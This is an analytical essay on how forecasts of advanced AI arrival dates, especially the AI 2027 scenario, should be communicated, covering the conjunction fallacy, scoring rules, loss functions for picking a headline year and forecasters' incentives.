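Every detail added to a story makes the whole less likely, because one more thing has to come true, but readers often feel that it makes the story more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in experiments published in 1983. They called the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone the conjunction fallacy.

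In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, took part in an experiment. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break in relations, and their average estimate was more than three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

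The effect was smaller with other stories. A group of 245 students gave an average probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

Each person in these experiments saw only one version, which is also how most people encounter a scenario. A reader of AI 2027 gets a chain of causes leading to superhuman AI in 2027, without a plain statement of how likely that is. The experiments didn't test book-length stories or forecasts about AI, so they don't show how far AI 2027 raised anyone's estimate. But they give a reason to expect a scenario to shift readers' estimates towards its date, and the effect appeared in professional forecasters too.

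Lifland accepted the underlying logic. He told AXRP that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, and knew that many individual details were unlikely. For instance, he recalled thinking that the specific set of goals they gave the AIs in the story had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way of judging probabilities.

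They also found that wording could reduce the error. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when the questions asked how many out of 100 men instead. A scenario writer could likewise state how many futures out of 100 would reach the milestone by the story's date.

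### The climate precedent

Climate researchers had a similar argument. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say how likely each one was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in Nature in 2001 that policymakers have to weigh how likely a dangerous outcome is, and that if experts won't give probabilities, less expert people will make up their own.

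Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in Nature the same year. Natural scientists can get probabilities from repeated measurements, but the century happens only once, and emissions depend on political and economic choices not yet made. They worried that probabilities from experts would hide this uncertainty behind false precision.

This is a serious defence for writers who have no probabilities to give. It doesn't help the AI 2027 team much, because Kokotajlo and Lifland already had medians and had published models with full distributions. They have also since found a way to deal with choices that haven't been made yet, by forecasting what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

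Later events gave Schneider more support. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in Nature about the use of RCP8.5, the highest of a later set of four emissions pathways. Its developers had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, with warming of about 5°C by 2100 and a fivefold increase in coal use. Many researchers, policymakers and journalists came to treat it as "business as usual", although Hausfather and Peters put warming under the policies of the time closer to 3°C. They asked users of the pathway to label it clearly as an unlikely worst case.

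The year 2027 was a much less extreme choice for AI than RCP8.5 was for climate, since it was the single most likely year in Kokotajlo's forecast. But readers of climate research had other pathways to compare with RCP8.5. Lifland told AXRP that the team gave AI 2027 two endings partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were. The endings split only after AI has taken over AI research in 2027, so both give readers the same date for that step.

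## The view that the full probabilities should come first

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on risks to humanity's future, thinks a single year is the wrong way to sum up a timeline. His main example in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, is Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI at the time. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, four years away. Ord expected almost everyone who heard "4 years" to take it as three to five, but Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance of a wait longer than 25.

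Ord wants forecasters to hold broad timelines as well as publish them, and his first reason is that well-informed people disagree. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues that to hold a narrow forecast, you have to think it very unlikely that the experts who disagree with you see things more clearly than you do. If you trust two forecasters equally, and one gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2030 and the other 10%, your own estimate should be about 35%, which leaves most of the probability after 2030.

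His second reason is that many of these experts make broad forecasts themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three distributions had the same skewed shape and overlapped a lot.

The argument from disagreement is weaker when a forecaster has strong new evidence that the others haven't yet taken into account. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier, and the biggest reason was a report by METR. A reader who found that report convincing could reasonably put less weight on older forecasts. But Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, so each of them still left at least 35% for later years or "never", which a headline of "2027" would hide.

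Ord also thinks a single date is bad for planning. He divided Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential terms, which gave a 28% chance of arrival in the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the forecast. Ord's own median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks a book takes about five years to have a real impact and sees about a one-in-five chance of such AI arriving before then, so he considers books still worth writing, whereas someone who had heard only "2027" might never start one.

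One researcher replied on a forum that most people should still concentrate on the case where AI arrives early. The researcher argued that fewer people will have had time to work on that case, that it is easier to plan for a world like today's, and that the work should remain useful if AI comes later. The researcher agreed with Ord that the distribution should be wide, and gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. Because the researcher stated these numbers, readers can judge whether they are high enough to justify the advice.

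### A range in the title

The ranges are wider still for superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI that beats the best humans at nearly every kind of mental work, by twice the margin by which those humans beat a typical professional. Earlier in 2026, a forum reader calculated the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the two lead forecasters' dates. Kokotajlo's gap was 168 years (2027 to 2195), and Lifland's was 137 years (2028 to 2165).

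These ranges date from that time and shouldn't be quoted as the team's present view. The November update put much more probability on the next few years, which makes the median earlier. It may have changed the 90th percentile much less, because that depends on how the forecaster spreads the probability over later years.

The same reader suggested that a title like "AI 2027–2047" would have made the scenario's uncertainty harder to ignore, although even that range would understate it. The reader was replying to a complaint that authors attach a dozen caveats to their numbers and readers ignore every one. The suggestion has considerable merit, because a newspaper can drop a footnote more easily than half of a title.

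However, a range without a probability is also easy to misread. Readers might assume that the middle of the range, 2037, is the best guess, or that every year in it is equally likely. In the invented forecast used earlier, 57% of the probability falls in 2027–2030, the first four of the title's 21 years. Readers also can't tell from the title whether the authors thought the chance of arrival between 2027 and 2047 was 60% or 95%.

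### Grading a forecast

Another argument for publishing the distribution is that people can then grade the probabilities. A headline year is either right or wrong, so its grade is the same whether the forecaster gave that year a 20% or a 70% chance.

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The best-known example is the logarithmic score, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. An online introduction to forecasting, *Scoring Rules*, recommends it to readers who will remember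 only one rule, and defines it with the natural logarithm:

score = ln(the probability given to what actually happened)

A forecaster who gave the outcome 100% scores 0. Any lower probability gives a negative score, and scores nearer to zero are better.

A rival more confident than the invented team might put 70% on 2027 and only 3% on 2029, but both would publish the headline "2027".

| Forecaster | Chance given to 2027 | Score if it arrives in 2027 | Chance given to 2029 | Score if it arrives in 2029 |
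|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented team | 20% | −1.61 | 12% | −2.12 |
| Confident rival | 70% | −0.36 | 3% | −3.51 |

Both headlines say 2027, but the rival gave that year three and a half times the probability the team did, while the team gave 2029 four times the probability the rival did. A reader who trusted them equally at the start should therefore have 78% trust in the rival if the milestone arrives in 2027, or 80% in the team if it arrives in 2029. Judged by their headlines alone, both would be right in the first case and wrong in the second. A bare "2027" can't be scored by probability without guessing what probability was meant. Taken literally, as a 100% chance, it would score 0 for a hit and minus infinity for a miss.

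The rule also discourages exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster privately sees a 20% chance of arrival in 2027 and has to state a probability for a yes-or-no question about it. The expected score for an honest answer is:

0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8 ≈ −0.50

Claiming 70% to alarm people would lower the expected score to −1.03, and claiming 1% to sound sober would lower it to −0.93. This only matters to forecasters who care about their scores. Someone who mainly wants to spread a warning may accept a bad score to get attention.

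The logarithmic score gives no credit for near misses. If the milestone arrives in 2029, a forecaster who gave 3% to 2029 and 97% to 2028 gets the same score as one who gave 3% to 2029 and 97% to 2060. Some other strictly proper rules would give the first forecaster a better score, and most people would probably agree. Despite this drawback, Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recommends always including the logarithmic score. It is the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to what happened, and changing the scale of the forecast doesn't affect which forecaster scores better.

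The scale matters for timelines because forecasters can work in calendar years or in the logarithm of the years remaining, which squeezes distant dates together. Under the alternatives that Du examined, one forecaster could score better on the first scale and another on the second. Du also points out that different strictly proper rules can rank the same two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders. It would therefore be sensible to choose the rule before anyone knows the outcome.

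People can grade the forecasts before the milestone arrives. The invented team gives a 72% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of 2027, and the rival gives at most 30%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the team would score −0.33 and the rival −1.20 at best. People could repeat the check every year, though ten such checks would provide much less evidence than ten unrelated forecasts, since they would all concern the same delay.

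### What rounding loses

Forecasters could instead describe their probabilities in words. One reader of the AI Futures Project's correction to the newspapers suggested using a standard set of expressions more consistently. American intelligence analysts use such a scale, in which "unlikely" means 20–45% and "likely" means 55–80%.

On that scale, the invented team would call arrival by the end of 2027 (28%) and by the end of 2028 (44%) "unlikely", and arrival by the end of 2029 (56%) "likely". Readers given only these words would miss the sixteen-point increase from 2027 to 2028, and the smaller, twelve-point increase from 2028 to 2029 would look like a change of mind.

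In a 2018 paper in International Studies Quarterly, Jeffrey Friedman and four colleagues tested this kind of rounding on 888,328 numerical forecasts about world politics. They rounded the forecasts into categories that match common verbal expressions, including the ones recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. The result held under different scoring rules and didn't depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons.

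This is good evidence that people can make finer distinctions than "likely" and "unlikely" about complicated political events. It is weaker evidence about AI timelines, because the forecasters in that study answered many questions with fairly near deadlines and could learn from the results. Nobody has had that kind of practice forecasting the arrival of superhuman AI, and some critics doubt that probabilities for it mean anything. The study doesn't show that a difference between 28% and 30% is meaningful, but a difference between 28% and 44% is large enough that forecasters who believe in it should probably report it.

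### Anthropic's early 2027

Leaving out a probability can make a prediction harder to test, as happened with Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. The company made the prediction in March 2025, in recommendations to the White House on AI policy. When Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set out to test it in late 2025, he found several versions of it.

In a blog post about its recommendations, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and cited an essay by Amodei. But Amodei had written only that it "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. In the recommendations, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". Greenblatt thought the last statement implied perhaps an 80% chance of powerful AI by January 2029. For early 2027, he considered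 interpretations of Anthropic's view ranging from about 25% to more than 50%, and used about 50% as a working assumption.

Greenblatt also had to define the event. Amodei had described AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work on its own for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt inferred that such AI should be able to take over virtually all AI research, most remote scientific research within any one company or laboratory, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. He proposed counting the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, which is a generous reading of "early".

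He could only then compare it with his own forecast of about 6%. The scores below use his deadline and two of the probabilities Anthropic might have meant.

| Forecast | Score if powerful AI arrives in time | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if it meant 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Anthropic, if it meant 25% | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| Greenblatt, at 6% | −2.81 | −0.06 |

If the deadline passes without powerful AI, Anthropic's error will look much worse on the first reading than on the second. When a company hasn't stated a probability, it and its critics can each choose the reading that suits them afterwards.

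Greenblatt based his low figure mainly on trends. METR's measurements suggested that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed about half the time at easily checked software tasks that take people 16 hours, and he thought powerful AI by early 2027 required far faster progress than that. To find out what Anthropic's view implied for 2026, he compressed the events in *AI 2027* to about 60% of their length. On that schedule, by June 2026 AI would be making research engineers almost three times as productive and would usually succeed at tasks that take employees two weeks.

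He also said in advance that if that happened, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15%, with 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031. This is much more useful than the 6% alone, because readers can check the evidence in June and see how far his forecast should have moved. He knew of no comparable predictions from Anthropic for early 2026 except Amodei's about the share of code written by AI, and he considered that share a poor measure of useful output.

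Both forecasts date from 2025, and the evidence has changed a lot since, so neither necessarily reflects what Anthropic or Greenblatt believes at the end of 2026. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. That makes early arrival more plausible than it was when Greenblatt wrote, but it doesn't settle the original prediction, which on his reading has until mid-2027 to come true.

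### When the range is very wide

The main objection to putting the range first is that it may tell readers almost nothing. Ord himself imagined a smart policymaker who finally understands Kokotajlo's distribution and replies, "you have no idea when it will happen". He thought this was a pretty good summary, though it understated how much information the forecast contains.

People often dislike wide ranges even when they are right. In 1995 the researchers Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster asked people to choose between two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations, one of 140 to 150 and the other of 50 to 300. The correct number was 159, but most people preferred the first estimate, which was wrong but close. Yaniv and Foster explained such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In their model, people try to keep this quantity low:

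(distance from the middle of the range to the truth ÷ width of the range) + weight × ln(width of the range)

Suppose a milestone arrives at the start of 2030 and the weight is 1. A forecast of "2027 to 2029", counted as two years wide, has its midpoint two years from the truth and scores 1 + 0.69 = 1.69. A forecast of "2027 to 2052" contains the right date but scores 0.38 + 3.22 = 3.60. On this model, readers would prefer the wrong forecast, so forecasters who want to please them have a reason to make their ranges too narrow.

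That is a problem for anyone who publishes only a range, but less of one for someone who publishes the chance of arrival by particular dates, because two forecasts with the same range can lead to very different decisions. Suppose two forecasters both give an 80% interval of 2027 to 2052, but one sees a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029, like Kokotajlo in Ord's example, and the other sees 12%. A government is considering a precaution that costs $2 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage, but only if AI arrives by that date. The precaution would prevent $2.8 billion of damage on average under the first forecast, which justifies its cost, but only $1.2 billion under the second, which doesn't. The government can make this decision without knowing whether the upper end of the range should be 2052 or 2195.

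Ord makes a similar point with a volcano that has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor of the nearby town may not know when it will erupt, but would be irresponsible to act as though it won't erupt next year just because experts think that's also credible.

In a forum discussion, Ord suggested telling people who don't want to look at a graph that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is short enough to quote and gives two fixed dates, but "can't rule out" could mean 2% or 40%, so adding percentages would improve it. The wording matters a great deal because publishing the distribution somewhere else isn't enough. The AI Futures Project put its full distributions online in December 2025, and several newspapers still reported a single year.

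## The view that the date should be moved on purpose

If newspapers are going to report a single year anyway, forecasters could choose the year they think will do the most good. Some supporters of this approach favour an early date, because being caught unprepared by advanced AI would be worse than preparing too soon. Others favour a late date, because a prediction that visibly fails can discredit the whole warning.

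The two sides argued in the comments on Toby Ord's Forethought essay, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026. One reader thought the AI 2027 team should have picked a year from 2028 to 2030, to keep the scenario "relevant for longer". The reader feared that once 2027 had passed, people would say "those tech-bro idiots they're always wrong". The reader also thought a later year would lose little urgency, since to the general public even 2030 "still feels mega-soon and sci-fi". The reply mentioned earlier was that it could just as well be "prudent to warn people of significant risks".

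Kokotajlo and colleagues denied doing either. They wrote on the front page of AI 2027 that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was "predictive accuracy".

### Why name an early date

In another forum discussion, a participant guessed at the reasoning behind AI 2027. AI 2027 might have been based on only a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2027, but if that was a hundred times what most people assumed, people needed to think the possibility through. Kokotajlo thought early arrival was much more likely than that, but the guess is a good statement of the case for an early date.

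The case is strongest for preparations that take a long time and keep their value. Suppose a government needs two years to train inspectors for AI companies. If it plans for 2027 and the milestone arrives in 2031, it pays four years of salaries before it needs the inspectors. If the dates are reversed, it has no inspectors when it needs them and can't make up the lost time. The case is weaker for someone thinking of leaving university because of a headline, since they may not get their place back either.

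Recent forecasts of AI progress have more often been too low than too high. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The biggest underestimates came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts came closer but also underestimated progress. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Todd's own March 2025 article, which many readers had accused of believing company hype, was also too cautious.

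This is a good reason for forecasters to raise their probabilities of early arrival, but not to move the date while leaving the probabilities unchanged. A forecaster who corrects the probabilities for the bias and then also names an early date because of it counts the same evidence twice. Eighteen months is also a short record for judging forecasts about decades.

### Why name a late date

Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, urged people worried about AI catastrophe to reconsider their focus on it if the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as in mid-2025. Valentine compared the proposal to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell an investment once its price falls to a set level. Valentine worried that warnings about AI can seem more urgent every year when they are really repeating the same claim that AGI is about to arrive.

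Some comments on that post described the harm an early date could do. One was about "crying wolf" and exhausting people who had been alarmed for years. Another was that if AI 2027 failed, people would use the failure to dismiss other predictions, including ones that forecasters considered more likely. This would hurt people who had never predicted 2027. One participant, whose median was 2030–2032, expected that in 2028 it would still feel as though only a few years were left. By then, the public might have stopped listening to this participant as well as to those who had predicted 2027.

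A later date reduces the risk of a visible miss. In the invented forecast used throughout, the chance that the named year ends without the milestone is 72% for 2027 and 44% for 2029. But a later date also increases the chance that the milestone arrives before it. To reduce the risk of a miss to 20%, the invented team would have to name the end of September 2033, and the milestone would then have an 80% chance of arriving before that date.

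A commenter who thought the AI 2027 team's timelines were too aggressive still told them that the title "AI 2029" would have protected them no better. The commenter assumed that critics would ask whether AI still looked like a normal technology at the end of 2027, and the year in the title hardly matters for that question. Two more years would help quite a lot with critics who check whether the milestone arrived on time. But newspapers applied neither test. They reported a setback nearly two years before 2027 was over because the authors had changed their minds, and a team with 2029 in its title would probably have had the same coverage. On this evidence, the commenter was mostly right.

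A late date can damage credibility too. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues published an update with the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Less than three months earlier Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had put the 50% date for a Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2028. If the team had spent 2026 naming 2032 to sound sober, it would have had to explain a five-year change that only partly reflected a change in its beliefs, just as it was asking for an urgent slowdown of AI development.

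Besides damaging reputations, a wrong date can lead funders who act on it to misdirect their money, even if no newspaper notices the error. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) blamed bad AI timelines for misdirecting the funding of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, although he presented this as a belief he wanted readers to check.

### Choosing a date by the cost of mistakes

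Both sides are making claims about a loss function, which is a rule for how bad each kind of forecasting error is. Once someone has chosen a loss function, they can calculate the best date to name from the probabilities.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that a well-informed forecaster can lose to an ignorant one if nobody specifies which statistic to report. He simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a very volatile asset price. A statistician who understood the process behind the prices always reported the true mean for the day, while a pessimist who knew nothing always reported 0.05. The pessimist's average error, ignoring direction, was 0.96, slightly better than the statistician's 0.97. Reporting the median minimizes this kind of error, and the distribution was so lopsided that the median was less than half the mean. A forecaster with the statistician's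 knowledge who reported the median had an average error of 0.86.

AI timelines are also lopsided, so the same problem arises. *AI 2027* gave its readers a "best guess", and Gneiting quotes three economists who complain that surveys ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best". *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) likewise says it is "rarely evident" which feature of a distribution a single forecast should report. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance how their errors will be scored, or asking them for a named statistic such as the median.

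The table applies several common loss functions to the invented forecast.

| What the forecaster is trying to do | Best date to name |
|---|---|
| Name the exact year | 2027 |
| Come within a year either way | Start of 2028 |
| Be right to within a factor of two | Any time in the first half of 2029 |
| Keep the average miss small | Mid-2029 (the median) |
| Keep the average squared miss small | Early 2032 (the mean), if the last 13% falls in 2050 |

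The third row comes from medicine. Gneiting cites a suggestion that most people would accept a forecast of two months to live as reasonably accurate if the patient died after one to four months. Counting from the start of 2026, a date three years away would pass this test if the milestone arrived between mid-2027 and the end of 2031, which has a 54% chance. The date in the last row is so much later because squaring the errors makes one twenty-year miss as bad as 400 one-year misses, which pulls the date towards the distant tail.

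Each of these loss functions, on its own scale, treats early and late misses of the same size alike. People who want to move the date think one direction is worse. Let *a* be the loss for each year the milestone arrives before the named date, when people are unprepared. Let *b* be the loss for each year it arrives after that date, when people have prepared too soon or lost faith in the warning. Let *F* be the probability that the milestone has arrived by the named date.

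Now suppose the forecaster considers naming a date one day later. If the milestone will have arrived by then, which has probability *F*, the change adds a day's worth of *a*. If it won't, the change saves a day's worth of *b*. It pays to keep moving the date later until the expected loss equals the expected saving:

a × F = b × (1 − F), so F = b ÷ (a + b)

The best date is therefore a percentile, a result that Gneiting traces to textbooks of the 1960s. It still holds if the milestone may never arrive, because moving the date a day later reduces the penalty by the same amount whether the milestone comes after that or not at all.

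| How the forecaster weighs the two mistakes | Percentile | Best date in the invented forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Being unprepared is four times as bad (a = 4b) | 20th | August 2027 |
| Both are equally bad (a = b) | 50th | Mid-2029 |
| Naming too early a date is three times as bad (b = 3a) | 75th | August 2032 |

Three forecasters who agree completely about AI could thus publish headlines of 2027, 2029 and 2032.

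The best date depends only on the ratio of the two harms. Doubling both leaves the date unchanged, so enormous stakes don't by themselves favour an early date. Someone who thinks false alarms do no harm should set *b* to zero, and the best date is then today, whatever the evidence. Defenders of early dates therefore have to say how harmful a false alarm is, and defenders of late dates have to say how harmful being unprepared is, but neither side of the forum exchange did so.

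Readers can learn little from a headline date about why it was chosen, because different reasons can lead to the same date. Alexander put the year in AI 2027's title at about the 20th percentile, which is where the formula would put it for someone who thought being unprepared was four times as bad as preparing too early. But Lifland explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work.

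### If a miss does its damage all at once

A loss that grows by the same amount each year describes inspectors' salaries better than damage to a reputation. People may mock a failed prediction about equally whether AI arrives one year late or ten. Suppose instead that predicting AI too early does a fixed amount of harm, however late AI arrives, while each year of being unprepared still adds the same amount of harm.

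If the fixed damage is as bad as three years of being unprepared, the best date in the invented forecast is the end of 2028. Moving the date later helps only while the chance that the milestone has already arrived is less than three times the yearly chance of arrival. The chance that it has arrived by the end of 2028 is 44%. Three times the yearly chance is 48% in 2028 but only 36% in 2029, so the forecaster should not move the date past the end of 2028. If the damage is as bad as ten years of being unprepared, the same reasoning gives September 2031.

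So the credibility argument could justify a date before the median or one more than two years after it, depending on how much trust a missed date destroys. An appeal to prudence can't settle that, because it depends on how readers behave.

The forecaster's interests may also differ from the public's. A date that proves too early makes the forecaster look foolish, but if it proves too late, the public is unprepared and the forecaster shares the blame with nearly everyone else. A forecaster who names a late date to keep the warning credible is also protecting their career, and may find it hard to tell which motive explains how far they moved the date.

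### Whether forecasters do this in practice

Economists provide some of the best evidence, because one long-running American survey asks them for both a single figure and a set of probabilities. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) used the survey to check whether the two matched for economic growth and inflation. Most of the single figures were quite close to the centre of the same person's probabilities. Those that differed tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the forecaster's own mean, median or mode.

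This kind of check can miss small departures because the economists give probabilities for ranges of growth or inflation, just as the invented team gives them for whole years. From the yearly figures, a reader can tell only that the invented team's median is somewhere in 2029. The reader would know that a headline of 2031 was not the median, but could not rule out January 2029.

The result suggests that professional forecasters mostly report a figure near the middle of what they believe, shifted modestly toward optimism. The choice between mean, median and mode doesn't seem to explain the shift, since the figures tended to be more optimistic than all three. It's harder to tell whether the economists shifted their figures on purpose. It's also unclear which way AI forecasters would shift theirs, because early arrival is good news for a company raising money and bad news for someone who expects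 a disaster.

Publicity is a more specific motive. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters whose pay depends on their accuracy and on the publicity they bring their employers. The publicity goes to whoever turns out to be right, and forecasters who made the same correct prediction share it.

If 100 forecasters who accept the invented forecast and care only about publicity all name 2027, each has a 20% chance of winning a hundredth of the prize, for an expected share of 0.2%. One who switches to 2035 has a 3% chance of winning the whole prize, so the expected share is fifteen times as large. Others will also switch to years nobody has named, until no one can gain by switching. At that point 20 of them name 2027, 16 name 2028, 12 name 2029 and three name 2035, in exact proportion to the probabilities they all accept. An outsider would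 wrongly conclude that the forecasters strongly disagree about the probabilities.

When forecasters also care about accuracy, they bunch more closely around the average. Laster and colleagues showed that the forecasters who value publicity most take the most extreme positions.

They tested this on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth made by 129 firms between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from press attention, were on average 0.82 percentage points away from the consensus. Industrial corporations, which mainly use their forecasts for internal planning, were on average only 0.37 points away. The type of firm explained 10% of the variation in how far forecasts strayed from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it. Straying usually made forecasts less accurate. Over the whole period, the consensus was more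 accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records to compare.

This evidence is indirect, as Laster and colleagues said. Independent forecasters may simply hold more unusual opinions, or be too confident in them. But the pattern is what one would expect if some firms chose their forecasts partly to be noticed.

The model fits AI timelines less well than it fits economic growth. A growth forecaster learns within about a year whether a bold forecast was right, while someone who names 2045 for advanced AI will wait a long time for any reward. Laster and colleagues also described the "Rolodex hypothesis", in which journalists keep calling people with extreme views whether or not those people are ever right. This seems closer to the case of AI, since AI 2027 became famous long before anyone could check its main prediction. However, Laster and colleagues didn't test the hypothesis,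 and forecasters also have an incentive to stay near the consensus, where they look well informed and won't be alone if they are wrong.

None of this shows that publicity moved the date in AI 2027, and Kokotajlo's earlier statements suggest it didn't. But publicity can distort what the public hears even if every forecaster is honest. If a hundred people publish their true medians and newspapers report only the earliest and the latest, readers will see only the extremes.

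### What a moved date hides

The most serious objection to moving the date is that readers can no longer tell what the forecaster believes. "August 2032" could be the median of someone who expects slow progress, or the invented team's forecast with three years added for credibility. The invented team thinks there is a 28% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, while the other forecaster might think there is almost none.

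Readers who don't know about the margin may add their own. Suppose the invented team names August 2027 as an early warning, and a cautious official mistakes it for the median. The official also thinks being unprepared is four times as bad as preparing too early, so wants an earlier date. In the team's forecast, the 20th percentile is a little under half as far away as the median. If the official shortens the wait until August 2027 in the same proportion, the plan will aim for late September 2026. The team gives only a 6% chance of arrival by then.

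The same can happen in the other direction. A reader who thinks AI forecasters' dates are always too early might add two years to whatever they say. If the team has already moved its date to August 2032, that reader will plan for August 2034, even though the team believes there is an 83% chance the milestone will arrive before then.

No single margin would suit everyone. A company protecting its AI models from theft might think that being unprepared is nine times as bad as preparing too soon, and would then plan for the 10th percentile, early February 2027. A university deciding when to replace a degree course might think that moving too soon is twice as bad as moving too late, and would then plan for late March 2031. Both can work out their dates from the full distribution, but not from a single date that the forecasters have already adjusted for a different kind of reader.

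Moving the date on purpose also makes it harder for readers to follow a forecaster's changes of mind. In the first months of 2026, the AI Futures Project revised Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Readers could see that this was a response to evidence. If the published date had included a strategic margin, they would have had to wonder whether the project had changed its view of AI or its view of what the public needed to hear. A forecaster who is caught adding such a margin for the sake of credibility will probably lose more credibility than they would have lost by missing a date.

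The best reply is that forecasters can state a belief and separately recommend caution. A traveller who expects a 40-minute drive to the airport may leave 90 minutes before check-in closes without misstating how long the drive should take. The invented team could write that it sees an even chance of arrival by mid-2029, and that it advises governments to be ready by August 2027 because it thinks each year of being unprepared would do four times as much harm as each year of preparing too soon. A reader who thinks the ratio is two to one can use the 33rd percentile instead, which falls in late April 2028.

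If forecasters add extra time because their model may have missed some delays, that time belongs in the first of these dates, since it is part of what they believe. Only the margin for the harm that mistakes could cause belongs in the second.

Publishing both dates would give journalists another pair of numbers to confuse, and the January 2026 coverage suggests that some would. A newspaper might well print "AI by August 2027" and leave out the advice to governments. But what the forecasters believed would still be on record, and they could correct the newspaper without admitting that the date had never been their forecast.

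## The view that no date or probability should be published

Some people don't want forecasters to publish any date or probability, but for very different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, believes that exchanging predicted dates is a harmful habit and that a missed date will discredit the warning. Others, many of them much less worried about AI than Yudkowsky, doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on an unprecedented event.

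### Yudkowsky's objection

In the discussion under his December 2025 post about Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky accused the AI 2027 team of "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He thought the team had made short-term gains at the expense of more cooperative people. He had long been telling people to stop "trading their stupid little timelines as if they were astrological signs". He hadn't complained about the title "AI 2027" before because he didn't expect complaining to have any effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed him for advice early on and would probably have chosen another title if he had objected. Yudkowsky noted that not objecting might have been a mistake.

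The case for publishing no date is partly the case for a late date taken to its extreme, since someone who names no date can't get it wrong. Yudkowsky also objects to forming the numbers at all. In a 2021 essay on Open Philanthropy's forecasts, he called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than the intuitions behind them, and he thought timelines were bad for people's mental health.

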